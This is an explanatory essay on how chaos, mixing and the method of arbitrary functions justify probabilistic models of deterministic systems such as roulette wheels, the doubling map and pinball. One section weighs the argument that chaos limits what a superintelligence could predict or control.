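# Why chaotic dynamics justify probabilistic models of deterministic environments, and where the justification fails

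## What can a probability mean if everything is already determined?

A deterministic system is one whose exact present state permits only one future. Planets moving under Newton's laws are the textbook case, and a pendulum clock or a tossed coin comes close enough. People still use probabilities to describe many such systems, including gases, the weather, dice and roulette wheels. This works well, and mathematicians and philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about why. The question matters to anyone who has to predict a deterministic system, because in practice no one knows its exact state.

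### States, rules and a wheel

A model of a deterministic system consists of a set of possible states and a rule that gives the state that follows each one. In *Probability Out Of Determinism*, Strevens follows the mathematician Eberhard Hopf in using a wheel of fortune as the example, which is useful because its odds are familiar. Such a wheel might have twenty equal sectors, alternately red and black, and a fixed pointer at the rim. Its state is its angle and speed, and the rule is that friction slows it down.

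Suppose friction slows a wheel by 0.2 turns per second every second. If the wheel starts at *v* turns per second, it makes *v*²/0.4 turns before it stops. If it starts at exactly 2 turns per second, with the pointer at the middle of a red sector, it makes ten full turns and stops on the same red sector. If it starts at 2.005, it travels one sector further and stops on black. When the starting angle is always the same, the starting speed alone determines the colour.

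An environment, meaning whatever an agent acts in and tries to predict, is deterministic in the same sense, except that outside inputs (such as a hand on the rim) must be included with the state and the rule. *Emergent Chance* (List and Pivato, 2015) defines determinism using histories, which are paths through the possible states over time. A history is deterministic if, at every moment, what has happened so far has only one possible continuation.

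Determinism does not imply that anybody can predict the system. Pierre-Simon Laplace treated determinism and predictability as one idea in 1820, when he imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in the universe and could therefore know the whole future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* separates the two, since a world can follow fixed laws even though no finite creature inside it could ever work out what comes next. Determinism also differs from fate. A fated event happens whatever anyone does, whereas the wheel would have stopped on the other colour if the croupier had pushed a little harder.

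Philosophers still disagree about how to define determinism for a whole world. On a common definition, any two possible worlds that agree on the past also agree on the future. Halvorson, Manchak and Weatherall (2026), in *Deterministic Theories*, object that it is unclear what "agree" means, for example whether a world with two identical particles agrees with one in which the particles have swapped places. They would rather treat determinism as a property of theories, which mathematicians can check once a theory is stated precisely. Determinism in this sense is enough for the wheel. Whether the actual world is deterministic remains an open question, since quantum mechanics has both deterministic and indeterministic versions, but quantum effects are negligible for an object as big as a wheel.

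### Why "one half" is a better forecast than "red"

A croupier releases a roulette wheel at about 2 turns per second. The colour it will stop on ten seconds later is already determined, but nobody at the table knows which it is. A forecaster could say "red" or give red a probability of one half. The second forecast is plainly better, even though "red" will be exactly right on about half of all spins and "one half" never will, because the wheel always stops on a single colour.

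This can be checked with the Brier score, which weather forecasters often use to grade themselves. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. On a wheel that stops on red half of the time, a forecaster who always predicts red with certainty scores 0 on the red spins and 1 on the black ones, for an average of 0.5. A forecaster who always gives one half scores 0.25 every time. For any fixed forecast *q* the average is 0.25 + (*q* − 0.5)², so no other fixed number does as well. Somebody who could measure the starting speed exactly would score 0, so one half is the best forecast only among those that ignore the speed.

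What would make the statement "red has probability one half" true depends on what kind of probability the speaker means.

*Credence* is an agent's degree of belief, and "my credence in red is one half" is true if the speaker is exactly as confident of red as of black. A *frequency* is a share of actual cases, and "the frequency of red is one half" is true if half of the spins in a stated collection stopped on red. A *chance* is a probability set by the world, not by anyone's beliefs, and "the chance of red is one half" is true if something about the wheel and the way people spin it makes that the probability.

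All of these interpretations have problems. A gambler who feels that black is due can hold a credence of 0.1 in red and report it truthfully, so the fact that someone holds a credence is no reason to adopt it. Defining probability as frequency gives the wrong answer for small collections of trials. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains for coins, a single trial can only have a frequency of 0 or 1, and an odd number of trials can never split evenly. A wheel spun 101 times would therefore have to count as biased, however carefully its maker had painted it.

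The problem with chance is different, because chance may not exist at all if everything is determined. List and Pivato describe someone who has watched the first half of an old recorded football match and gives the favoured team a probability of 2/3. The result was settled years ago, so the 2/3 is only credence. They propose a test: if a probability changes to 0 or 1 once complete information about the past is added, it was pure credence. By this test, the wheel's probability of 1/2 also looks like pure credence, since knowing the exact starting speed would change it to 0 or 1. Philosophers dispute whether that rules out real chances in a deterministic system, and List and Pivato think it does not.

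### Putting a curve over the starting speeds

Whichever kind of probability the half is, the usual first step in explaining it is to ask how the starting speeds vary. Suppose one croupier's spins all start at between 1.8 and 2.2 turns per second. The wheel makes 8.1 turns at the slow end and 12.1 at the fast end, a difference of four turns, or eighty sectors. The speeds in that range therefore fall into about eighty narrow bands that lead alternately to red and black.

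A density is a curve over those speeds, high where speeds are common or likely and low where they are rare, with a total area of 1 beneath it. The probability of red is the area under the curve within the red bands. This probability is close to one half for almost any reasonably smooth curve, which can be proved by an argument known as the method of arbitrary functions.

The curve may represent somebody's credences about the speed, the frequencies of speeds in past spins, or chances, if there are any. Drawing it does not settle which. Strevens points out that it also raises the same puzzle again, because if the croupier is as deterministic as the wheel, the curve itself still has to be explained.

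### How a fixed rule can look random

Nobody at the table sees a speed to three decimal places. Coarse-graining describes a system by groups of exact states that an observer does not distinguish. For instance, "red" groups every resting position in any of ten sectors. An observer who can detect only the group, by eye or with instruments, has partial observation of the system. Werndl, in *Determinism and Indeterminism*, represents this with an observation function, which assigns a reading to each exact state and may assign the same reading to many states.

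The smallest useful example has four exact states and two labels. The system cycles through the states in a fixed order, and the observer sees only the label, "left" or "right".

| Exact state | Label now | Next state | Next label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 2 | left |
| 2 | left | 3 | right |
| 3 | right | 4 | right |
| 4 | right | 1 | left |

This rule has no randomness, but an observer who sees "left" cannot tell whether the system is in state 1 or state 2. One of these states leads to "left" and the other to "right". The system visits both equally often, so in the long run "left" follows "left" half the time. Histories therefore branch at the level of labels, even though they never branch at the level of exact states. List (2019), in *The naturalistic case for free will part 3*, holds that this branching is real at its own level and not just a sign of the observer's ignorance. His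 critics reply that the exact state still determines what happens next.

But an observer who records two labels in a row can work out the exact state. For example, "left, left" means that the system is now in state 2, so "right" must come next. Any system with finitely many states and a fixed rule must eventually repeat itself, so a long enough record will reveal the pattern.

A deterministic system with infinitely many states can produce observations that look exactly like chance. Nolland (2025), in *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts*, uses a rule that takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, and drops the whole-number part, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. The observer sees only a label at each step, 0 if the number lies in the left half of the interval and 1 if it lies in the right half. In binary notation, this label is the first digit after the point, and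 doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so the labels spell out the binary expansion of the starting number. The only randomness is in the choice of that number. If it is picked at random from the whole interval, the labels are mathematically the same as independent tosses of a fair coin, and no record of earlier labels, however long, helps predict the next one.

The same is true beyond binary digits. Werndl's example is an equation that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz used in 1964 to model temperature. On a scale from 0 to 30 degrees, a temperature of *m* today gives 4*m*(1 − *m*/30) tomorrow. If the temperatures are sorted into eight suitably chosen bands, each band leads to one of two bands the next day, each with probability one half. A random process with eight states and those probabilities produces exactly the same statistics as the equation. More generally, mathematicians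 have proved for many deterministic models in science, including several from Newtonian physics, that at any finite measurement precision, some stochastic model (one that gives probabilities for what happens next instead of a single outcome) makes the same predictions.

Nolland concludes that being deterministic or random is a feature of how people represent a system, not of the system itself. Werndl disagrees, arguing that better instruments might reveal finer states, which only the deterministic model can accommodate. A broader theory that has passed many other tests, such as Newton's, may also support the deterministic model. For wheels and similar systems, Werndl's answer is more convincing because finer observations are often possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a ball on an idealised billiard table with a rounded obstacle in the middle. A record of which quarter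 of the table the ball is in every thirty seconds looks thoroughly random, but a record of its position in two-centimetre squares every tenth of a second does not look random at all.

### What "justified" could mean

An agent that acts in an environment needs to predict how the environment will respond. The part of the agent that makes these predictions is its world model, whether the agent learned it from experience or a designer built it in. A gambler's world model of the roulette wheel may be little more than "half red, half black".

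*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) breaks any such prediction into two steps. First, someone picks a few features of the situation and ignores the rest. Then a function turns those features into a number. Picking different features may change the number. In the four-state system, a model that uses one label can do no better than one half, while a model that uses two is never wrong.

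People who say the gambler is justified in using a probability of one half may mean any of three things, which are easy to confuse.

In a deterministic world, calling probabilities correct may mean that they match the frequencies. Höltgen calls a set of predictions calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of events that actually occur. A forecaster who gives red a probability of one half on each of a hundred spins is calibrated if fifty land red. Calibration is a modest achievement, because a forecaster who knew every starting speed could give red a probability of 1 on each spin that lands red and 0 on each that lands black. Those predictions would also be calibrated, but much more useful.

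A probability may mean that no available model predicts the outcome better, in which case it depends on which models a person has. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the standard odds do, and they used it successfully in casinos. The standard odds were then no longer the best model available to Thorp and Shannon, although the wheels were the same and the other players still had nothing better.

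Or they may mean that the probabilities are facts about the world, so that the probability of one half is a property of the wheel, much as its weight is. A model can match the frequencies perfectly without its probabilities being facts of this kind. Strevens imagines a universe containing an urn of balls, half of them red, from which people make 10,000 draws before the universe ends. By a fluke, 90% of the draws are red. A model that gave red a probability of 0.9 would match every draw ever made, but it would still be wrong about the urn, because further draws would most likely have split about evenly.

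Later arguments support these claims to different degrees. The claim that the probabilities match frequencies has the firmest support, which comes from the mathematics of wheels and similar devices and requires the starting states to be spread out smoothly enough. Whether a better model is available depends on the observer's instruments and computing power, and on whether someone else is choosing the states with the observer in mind. The claim that the probabilities are facts about the world is the hardest to establish, and philosophers disagree about it.

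## How does chaos make a deterministic system unpredictable?

When a gambler predicts where a roulette wheel will stop, the error in the prediction is proportional to the error in the measured speed. On the wheel described earlier, which starts at about 2 turns per second, an error of 0.001 turns per second in the measured speed moves the predicted resting point by about 0.01 turns, or a fifth of a sector.

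Better measurement improves predictions far less in a chaotic system, because the system multiplies any error over and over. The mathematician Henri Poincaré gave the example of weather, where an error of a tenth of a degree in the observations can make it impossible to predict where a cyclone will strike. Sustained research began after 1963, when Edward Lorenz found the same sensitivity to small errors in a simplified model of convection in fluids. None of this conflicts with determinism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) stresses.

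### Errors that multiply

Sensitive dependence is the rapid growth of small differences between starting states. The rule from the previous section that doubles a number and drops the whole-number part is the simplest example. Mathematicians write it as *x* → 2*x* mod 1 and call it the doubling map. Here is what it does to two numbers that differ by one ten-thousandth:

| Step | Start at 0.3 | Start at 0.3001 | Difference |
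|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3001 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8016 | 0.0016 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.8256 | 0.0256 |
| 11 | 0.4 | 0.6048 | 0.2048 |
| 12 | 0.8 | 0.2096 | 0.5904 |

An observer who sees only which half of the interval the number is in would notice no difference until step 11. After step 12, the two histories are unrelated.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a weak and a strong form of sensitive dependence. In the weak form, every state has arbitrarily close neighbours that eventually end up a fixed distance away, but this may take very long, and most other neighbours may stay close. In the strong form, nearly all neighbours separate exponentially, so an initial error δ grows to about δe^(λ*t*) after a time *t*.

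The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which small differences grow. A rule with a single variable multiplies a small error by the rule's slope at the current state, and λ is the long-run average of the logarithms of those slopes. The doubling map has slope 2 everywhere, so its exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step.

Because λ is an average, errors can shrink for a while even when it is positive. Lorenz's temperature equation, which turns a temperature of *m* today into 4*m*(1 − *m*/30) tomorrow, also has an exponent of ln 2 for nearly all starting temperatures, but its slope varies a lot. Temperatures of 1 and 1.3 degrees become 3.87 and 4.97, so an error of 0.3 degrees grows to 1.1. Temperatures of 15 and 15.3 degrees become 30 and 29.99, so the same error shrinks to about 0.01. Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*,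 points out that a positive exponent does not imply that errors grow exponentially over every short period, and that often they don't. Many scientists and philosophers have assumed that they must. Even Lorenz's convection model has regions where errors temporarily shrink.

### What a better measurement buys

Suppose a forecaster knows the starting state to within δ, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ. If errors grow at the average rate, that happens when

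δe^(λ*t*) = Δ.

Dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives

*t* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

This time is the prediction horizon. The initial error appears only inside a logarithm, so making an instrument a thousand times more accurate lengthens the horizon by (ln 1000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, however accurate it already was. For the doubling map, that is about ten steps. A forecaster who can tolerate an error of 0.25 gets about 8 steps from a measurement accurate to a thousandth, 18 from one accurate to a millionth, and 28 from one accurate to a billionth. On the roulette wheel, by contrast, the same improvement would make the final forecast's error a thousand times smaller.

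The formula is only a rule of thumb. Over a short forecast, errors may grow faster or slower than average. They also cannot grow forever in a bounded system, since two states can be no further apart than the system is wide. The formula also works only if the forecaster has the right rule. Someone who multiplies by 2.001 instead of 2 adds a new error at every step, even with a perfect measurement of the starting state.

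### Reading a number one digit at a time

The loss of precision is easy to see in the doubling map. At each step, the observer reads the next binary digit of the starting number, 0 if the state is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right.

Someone who measures the first ten binary digits, a precision of about one part in a thousand, can predict the first ten readings with certainty but has no information about the eleventh. A measurement a thousand times more precise supplies ten more digits, so it extends the prediction by ten steps.

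The digits also explain why the readings have the statistics of a fair coin. The numbers whose first three digits are 101 fill the interval from 0.625 to 0.75, which has length 1/8. In general, each string of *n* digits corresponds to an interval of length 1/2ⁿ. If the starting number comes from a uniform density, then any particular sequence of *n* readings has probability 1/2ⁿ, exactly as for *n* tosses of a fair coin, so the readings are fair and independent.

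Some starting numbers give readings that look nothing like coin tosses. One third is 0.010101… in binary, so its readings alternate forever, and 0.3 soon falls into the cycle 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8. Every fraction ends up in a cycle of some kind. There are infinitely many fractions, but together they have zero length, so a uniform choice has zero probability of hitting one. (Digital computers store only fractions, which complicates matters for simulated environments.)

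The doubling map discards digits, so it cannot run backwards. Werndl (2009), in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, uses a reversible two-dimensional relative called the baker's system. It stretches a square to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle and puts the right half on top of the left. The horizontal position follows the doubling map, while the vertical position stores the digits that the horizontal position loses, so each state has one past as well as one future. The same rule describes a physical system in which a particle bounces off several mirrors and keeps returning to a square. An observer who notes only whether the particle returns on the left or the right will record a sequence with exactly the statistics of fair coin tosses.

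### How a system forgets where it started

Choosing a starting number uniformly weights each set of numbers by its length. Length is a natural choice because the doubling map preserves it. For example, the numbers that land between 0.2 and 0.4 are those from 0.1 to 0.2 and those from 0.6 to 0.7, and these two intervals also have a total length of 0.2. A weighting of states that the dynamics leave unchanged is called an invariant measure.

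One rule can have many invariant measures. The doubling map turns 1/3 into 2/3 and 2/3 back into 1/3, so putting half of the weight on each of these two numbers also gives an invariant measure. Length has the further advantage of matching the share of time the system spends in each region in the long run, for nearly all starting numbers. Werndl calls a measure with this property a physical measure. "Nearly all" is itself defined in terms of length, which some philosophers find suspicious. For the temperature equation, the physical measure differs from length. It gives the band from 0 to 1.14 degrees a weight of one eighth, the same as the much wider band from 9.26 to 15 degrees.

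An invariant measure makes it possible to say exactly what it means for a system to forget its past. Let μ be the measure, and let *A* and *B* be any two sets of states. The system is mixing if

μ(starts in *A* and is in *B* after *n* steps) → μ(*A*)μ(*B*)

as *n* grows. In other words, learning that the system started in *A* eventually makes no difference to the probability of finding it in *B*. The usual comparison is with a drop of ink spreading through a glass of water. In the doubling map, suppose an observer learns that the starting number was below 1/8. For the next two steps the number is certain to be in the left half. From the third step on, the probability that it is in the right half is exactly one half, as it would be if the observer had learned nothing.

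A system can have sensitive dependence without mixing. Suppose two savings accounts both earn 10% a year, and one starts with a dollar more than the other. The difference grows exponentially, with a Lyapunov exponent of ln 1.1, and passes a million dollars after 145 years. But the richer account stays richer, and anyone who knows the opening balance to within 1% knows every later balance to within 1%, so modelling these accounts doesn't require probabilities. Mixing guarantees that some neighbouring states eventually separate, but not that they separate exponentially, and some mixing systems have no positive Lyapunov exponent.

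Werndl argues that mixing is the better definition of chaos, and that it explains what is new about chaotic unpredictability. Errors also grow in many systems that nobody considers chaotic. Chaotic systems differ because everything that happened long enough ago is practically irrelevant to predicting any event, to any chosen precision. Mixing is more useful for justifying a stochastic model than sensitive dependence, which explains why a precise forecast goes wrong but doesn't give the probabilities that should replace it. Mixing gives those probabilities, provided that the invariant measure is the right source for them.

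Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy measures how quickly a system produces new information. An observer sorts the system's states into a finite number of labelled groups and records the label at each step. The entropy is the average information that the next label adds to the whole past record, using the choice of groups that makes this value largest. For independent trials with outcome probabilities *p*ᵢ, the formula is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, so a coin that lands heads 90% of the time produces only 0.47 bits per toss. In the doubling map, each new label is as informative as a fair coin toss, so the entropy is one bit per step, or ln 2 in natural units, which equals the map's Lyapunov exponent. At each step, a forecaster loses one binary digit of precision, and an observer who keeps a record learns one more digit of the starting number.

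### When a rule and a random process look the same

The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who introduced this entropy in the 1950s, hoped it would separate deterministic scientific models, with zero entropy, from random ones, with positive entropy. The attempt failed because, as Werndl recounts, many deterministic systems turned out to have positive entropy, including some that obey Newton's laws.

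A more precise instrument does not always help, because stochastic models can match many deterministic systems at any finite precision. *Statistical properties of chaotic systems* (Ornstein and Weiss, 1991) shows this for certain deterministic systems using Markov processes, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. For any chosen precision, there is a Markov process whose histories match the system's histories one to one. Matched histories stay within that precision of each other, except in cases whose total probability can be made as small as one likes.

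In the baker's system, for example, we can divide the square into a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells. From any cell, the particle moves to one of two others, depending on its exact position within the first. We can then replace the particle with a token that hops between the centres of the cells, choosing between the two options by tossing a fair coin. The token's histories have the same statistics as the particle's, and matching histories never differ by more than about a thousandth of the square's width. An observer whose instrument is no more precise than that cannot tell the particle from the token. With a better instrument, the observer could rule out this token, but not one on a fine enough grid.

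Werndl proved that independent trials, such as coin tosses, cannot reproduce the observations of these deterministic systems at every level of precision. In the baker's system, a particle near 0.3 on the horizontal axis must move to near 0.6, but a process whose next state doesn't depend on its present one would sometimes put it elsewhere. Markov processes avoid this problem because the probabilities for their next state depend on the present one. Her results cover every system that is equivalent to a sequence of independent trials once its states are suitably relabelled, including billiard balls moving among rounded obstacles, Lorenz's convection model and the temperature equation. *On the Observational Equivalence of Continuous-Time Deterministic and Indeterministic Descriptions* (Werndl 2011) extends the results to systems that change continuously instead of in steps.

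One objection is that if the deterministic system and its random imitation disagreed at regular intervals, a patient observer could detect the pattern, however rare the disagreements were. Werndl accepts this, but replies that for several systems, including the temperature equation, there are Markov processes that match them with no disagreements.

A deterministic system can look random through coarse labels even if it isn't chaotic. Suppose a point jumps √2 − 1 (about 0.4142) of the way around a circle at every step. Neighbouring points stay exactly as far apart as they began, but an observer who sees only which half of the circle the point is in will find that "left" follows "left" about 17% of the time and "right" follows it about 83% of the time. Keeping a record of past readings helps the observer predict this system, whereas it doesn't help with the doubling map. Each reading narrows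 down where the point started, so the next reading becomes more and more predictable, and the entropy is zero.

Philosophers disagree about how these results should affect the choice of model. Patrick Suppes held that the deterministic and stochastic descriptions are equally good. John Winnie preferred the deterministic one because better instruments might reveal finer states. Werndl rejects both views, arguing that the choice depends on what else is known about the phenomenon. If a well-tested fundamental theory were stochastic, the stochastic description might be better even though no current measurement could confirm it.

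Werndl uses Galileo's theory of falling bodies to explain how a broader theory can support a deterministic model. Galileo's theory makes no predictions about planets, but planetary data support it indirectly because Newton's theory explains both planetary motion and falling bodies. A deterministic model of billiard balls gets the same sort of support from the other successes of Newtonian mechanics, while a deterministic model of the token on the grid does not.

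This seems right, and there is also a practical reason for it. The token model works just as well for someone who only wants to forecast the particle's next cell, but not for someone who wants to push the particle, because it cannot represent a push smaller than a cell, even though such a push could decide which cell comes next. Observational equivalence therefore justifies a stochastic model for an observer who has a fixed instrument and does not interfere. It does not show that the world is random, and the proofs assume a probability measure over the starting states without explaining where it comes from.

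### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Some writers have used the prediction horizon to argue that there are limits to what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could do. The clearest version is Heninger's *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (AI Impacts, 2023), which considers an idealised pinball table with three round disks, each 2 centimetres in radius and at least 5 centimetres from the others. The ball moves without friction, and the player tries to keep it bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

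If the ball's path is off by a small distance *d*, the ball strikes the disk at a slightly different point, where the surface faces a slightly different direction. For a disk of radius *R*, the angle of the surface changes by at least *d*/*R*. Reflection doubles this, so the ball leaves in a direction that is off by at least 2*d*/*R*. After travelling a distance *L* to the next disk, it is off by at least (2*L*/*R*)*d*. With *R* = 2 and *L* = 5, every bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

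Two paths that start an atom's width apart, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, are 2.4 centimetres apart after twelve bounces, because the gap grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. This is more than the radius of a disk, so if one path leads to the centre of a disk, the other misses it. By the horizon formula, with λ = ln 5 per bounce, a camera that locates the ball to a tenth of a millimetre allows useful prediction for a little over three bounces. Locating it a million times more precisely, to the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine bounces.

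Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball for more than twelve bounces, however much computing power it had. A superintelligence with better cameras and better machining might predict the eighth bounce better than people can, but it would soon reach the same limit. He argues that chaos also limits skill, because a player cannot plan for the ball's motion without predicting it.

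The number twelve is less fundamental than Heninger makes it. He says that the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than an atom's width. For an object as heavy as a pinball, about 80 grams, the principle allows a position at least ten million times more precise than that, with a negligible effect on the speed. Vibration and heat would limit the precision long before then. Heninger's claim about prediction still holds, because errors grow so fast that ten million times more precision adds only about ten bounces.

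### Steering instead of predicting

The inference from limits on prediction to limits on skill is much weaker, and Heninger himself supplies the main evidence against it. Professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, and repeat. They keep the ball away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. Heninger takes this as a sign of how much chaos limits players. Critics replied that it shows the opposite, since these players get very high scores without ever predicting a dozen bounces. Being unable to predict the ball's motion in one part of the table is weak evidence of a limit on scores if a good player never needs to send the ball there.

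A capable agent can also stabilise a chaotic system by repeatedly correcting it. The pinball calculation assumes that the player does nothing after launching the ball. If the player could instead see the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it after every bounce, perhaps with a magnet, the error might grow to a millimetre before each correction removed most of it. Controlling the ball for a thousand bounces would therefore need no more precision than controlling it for one. Engineers use the same principle to balance an upright pole on a moving cart, and the control of chaos is listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy among the achievements of the field.

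Sensitive dependence even reduces the effort needed for control, because it amplifies deliberate pushes as well as errors. Moving the ball by a tenth of a millimetre changes its position three bounces later by more than a centimetre.

To control a chaotic system, an agent must repeatedly observe it and act on it within the prediction horizon. If every bounce multiplies the error by five, the agent loses about 2.3 binary digits of precision per bounce and must gain at least that much new information about the ball to keep the error from growing. It also needs a way to push the system hard enough and soon enough. A magnet under the table may be enough for a pinball, but nobody has anything comparable for the atmosphere.

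So Heninger's argument establishes a limit, but a narrower one than he claims. No amount of intelligence can extract a detailed long-range forecast of a chaotic system from a measurement of limited precision. This restricts an agent that has to commit in advance, or that cannot observe or affect the system in the meantime. For example, an agent asked to name next month's winning lottery numbers without access to the machine would have to rely on probabilities, as everybody else does. An agent that is free to choose its methods can often use ones that do not depend on such forecasts. How many important tasks require these forecasts is an empirical question, and calculating the path of a pinball does not help to answer it.

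## Why do very different starting conditions give the same odds?

Suppose two croupiers take turns at the same roulette wheel. One releases it at very nearly 1.9 turns per second, while the other's speeds vary between 1.8 and 2.2. Their speeds have very different distributions, yet over many spins both see red about half the time. Mixing explains something similar in chaotic systems, but a roulette wheel isn't chaotic. The explanation for the wheel is older than chaos theory and takes only a few lines of mathematics.

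### Narrow bands under a smooth curve

The physiologist Johannes von Kries published the idea in 1886. He reasoned that if the red and black compartments were infinitely small, each would be as likely as its neighbour, so red and black would be equally likely overall. *On Error Operators Related to the Arbitrary Functions Principle* (Bouleau, 2006) notes that he gave no precise proof. Henri Poincaré supplied one in the 1890s, apparently without having heard of von Kries.

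The argument of Poincaré, in *Science and Hypothesis*, compares each red compartment with the black one beside it. Let *f* be the density over starting speeds, and suppose that every band of speeds leading to one colour has width *w*. Take a red band and the black band next to it, and let *M* and *m* be the highest and lowest values of *f* over the pair. The area under the curve is at most *Mw* in the red band and at least *mw* in the black one, so red's share exceeds black's by at most (*M* − *m*)*w*. Black's share can't exceed red's by more than that either. Adding up all the pairs gives

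|P(red) − P(black)| ≤ *w* Σ(*M*ₖ − *m*ₖ).

The sum on the right is no larger than the curve's total variation *V*, which is all of its climbing and all of its falling added together. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, each differs from one half by half of the gap between them:

|P(red) − ½| ≤ *wV*/2.

A curve with a single hump climbs to its peak and comes down again, so *V* is twice the height of the peak. A bell curve with standard deviation σ has a peak of about 0.4/σ, which makes the bound 0.4*w*/σ. If σ is 20 band widths, the probability of red is within 0.02 of one half, wherever the curve is centred. On the wheel with twenty sectors from the earlier sections, the bands are about 0.005 turns per second wide, so this describes a croupier whose speeds have a standard deviation of 0.1 turns per second. (The bands on that wheel narrow slightly as the speed rises. Poincaré avoided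 this complication by putting his density over the total angle turned, where the compartments are all the same size.)

The bound has to cover every curve with the same total variation, including some with sharp edges, so it is far larger than the actual error for bell curves. A Fourier calculation shows that the largest error for a bell curve is roughly (2/π)e^(−π²σ²/(2*w*²)). When σ is 20 band widths, this error has more than 800 zeros after the decimal point. Even when σ is a single band width, red's probability is within 0.005 of one half.

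Some density curves give different odds. Suppose all of a croupier's speeds lay between 1.8 and 2.2 turns per second and fell only in the red bands. This croupier would always get red. The density would have forty spikes, each of height 5, and a total variation of 400. The bound would then be 1, which is too weak to rule out any odds.

Poincaré assumed only that the density is continuous. That assumption is too weak, because a continuous curve can also have forty spikes. Mazliak (2012), in *Poincaré's Odds*, finds Poincaré's writing on the wheel somewhat sloppy and notes that he never really justified assuming continuity. Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, states that for any one density with a bounded slope, enough compartments will bring the odds of red as close to one half as desired. But he also notes that for any fixed number of compartments, however large, some density with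 a steep enough slope makes red almost certain.

### Which number the odds settle on

Strevens names the properties that the proof uses. A system is *microconstant* for an outcome if the same proportion of the initial conditions in every small range leads to that outcome. This proportion is the *strike ratio*. The ranges must not be too small, because a range that fits inside a single band contains only one colour. A density is *macroperiodic* if it is nearly flat over each of these ranges. When the system is microconstant and the density is macroperiodic, the probability of the outcome is close to the strike ratio.

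The strike ratio need not be one half. If the pattern of bands repeats every *L* and a proportion *p* of each repeat leads to red, the same proof gives

|P(red) − *p*| ≤ *p*(1 − *p*)*LV*.

If a wheel is painted red, black, black in a repeating pattern, and the bell curve is again 20 bands wide, the probability of red is within 0.027 of one third. The paint pattern and the laws of friction fix the strike ratio, and the croupier has almost no influence on it. If the wheel wobbled as it turned, it might not be microconstant, and the croupier's habits could then matter a great deal.

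Both properties depend on how one measures the initial conditions. Imagine a peculiar speedometer whose scale stretches every red band to twice the width of a black one. On that scale the strike ratio for red is two thirds. An ordinary croupier's density, though, would be half as high over the red bands as over the black ones, so it would no longer be macroperiodic, and the probability of red would still be one half. The strike ratio gives the right odds only on a scale that also makes the density smooth. (Why the density should be smooth on an ordinary scale is a separate problem that the mathematics leaves open.)

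### Why one spin says nothing about the next

To behave like a coin, a wheel must also produce independent outcomes, so that past colours don't change the odds of the next one. A wheel that alternated strictly between red and black would stop on red half the time, but a gambler who noticed the pattern could win every bet.

A point on a plane can represent two consecutive spins, with one speed along each axis. The bands cross to form a grid of tiny squares, and any two-by-two block contains one square for each combination: red-red, red-black, black-red and black-black. If the joint density, which measures how common each pair of speeds is, is nearly flat over these blocks, each combination has a probability of about one quarter, so the two spins are nearly independent. The same argument extends to any number of spins. For three, the squares become cubes and each combination has a probability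 of about one eighth.

Strevens points out that the colours of successive spins can be independent even if the speeds are not. Suppose a croupier's speeds have a standard deviation of 20 band widths and a correlation of 0.99 from one spin to the next, so that a fast spin nearly always follows a fast spin. Given the exact speed of one spin, the speed of the next follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.8 band widths. By the Fourier formula, the probability of red is still within 10⁻¹⁵ of one half. Independence would fail if the croupier could repeat a speed to within a small fraction of a band, which on this wheel means about a thousandth of a turn per second. The joint density of the two speeds would then be a thin ridge along the diagonal, and the same colour would usually come up twice in a row.

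Poincaré used the wheel to explain a mistake gamblers make. After six reds they bet on black, because they have noticed that seven reds in a row are rare. Six reds followed by a black are just as rare, at one chance in 128, but gamblers don't remember those sequences.

### Faster wheels and scattered asteroids

Narrower bands make the bound smaller, and Poincaré's successors studied what happens as the width of the bands approaches zero. Émile Borel and Maurice Fréchet weakened the assumption about how smooth the density must be. Bohuslav Hostinský extended the method to two variables, using a needle dropped on a table ruled with more and more lines. But a real wheel has a fixed number of compartments, so in the 1930s Eberhard Hopf kept that number fixed and considered faster spins. On the wheel with twenty sectors, the bands at 4 turns per second are half as wide as at 2.

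Strevens objects that no croupier spins a wheel infinitely fast, so the wheel's behaviour in that limit can't explain what happens at ordinary speeds. Butterfield replies that analysing the limit can also show how quickly the odds approach their limiting value. For the wheel, the objection doesn't apply to the bound *wV*/2, which involves no limit. The bound gives the most that the odds can differ from one half for the actual *w* and *V*.

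Poincaré's other example was the asteroids between Mars and Jupiter, which lie almost evenly around the zodiac. He wanted to explain this without knowing how they were originally arranged. If each orbit is treated as a circle, an asteroid with starting angle *Y* and angular speed *X* has angle *tX* + *Y* mod 2π at time *t*, ignoring whole turns. By Poincaré's theorem, if *X* and *Y* have a joint density, the distribution of this angle approaches uniform as *t* grows, whatever the density's shape.

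The proof resembles the one for the wheel. As *t* grows, sin(*tX* + *Y*) goes through a full cycle over an ever smaller range of speeds. The density is nearly flat over each cycle, so the positive and negative parts cancel, as red and black do on the wheel, and the average of the sine approaches zero. The same holds for the sine and cosine of every positive whole-number multiple of the angle. Fourier analysis shows that when all of these averages are zero, the distribution around the circle is flat.

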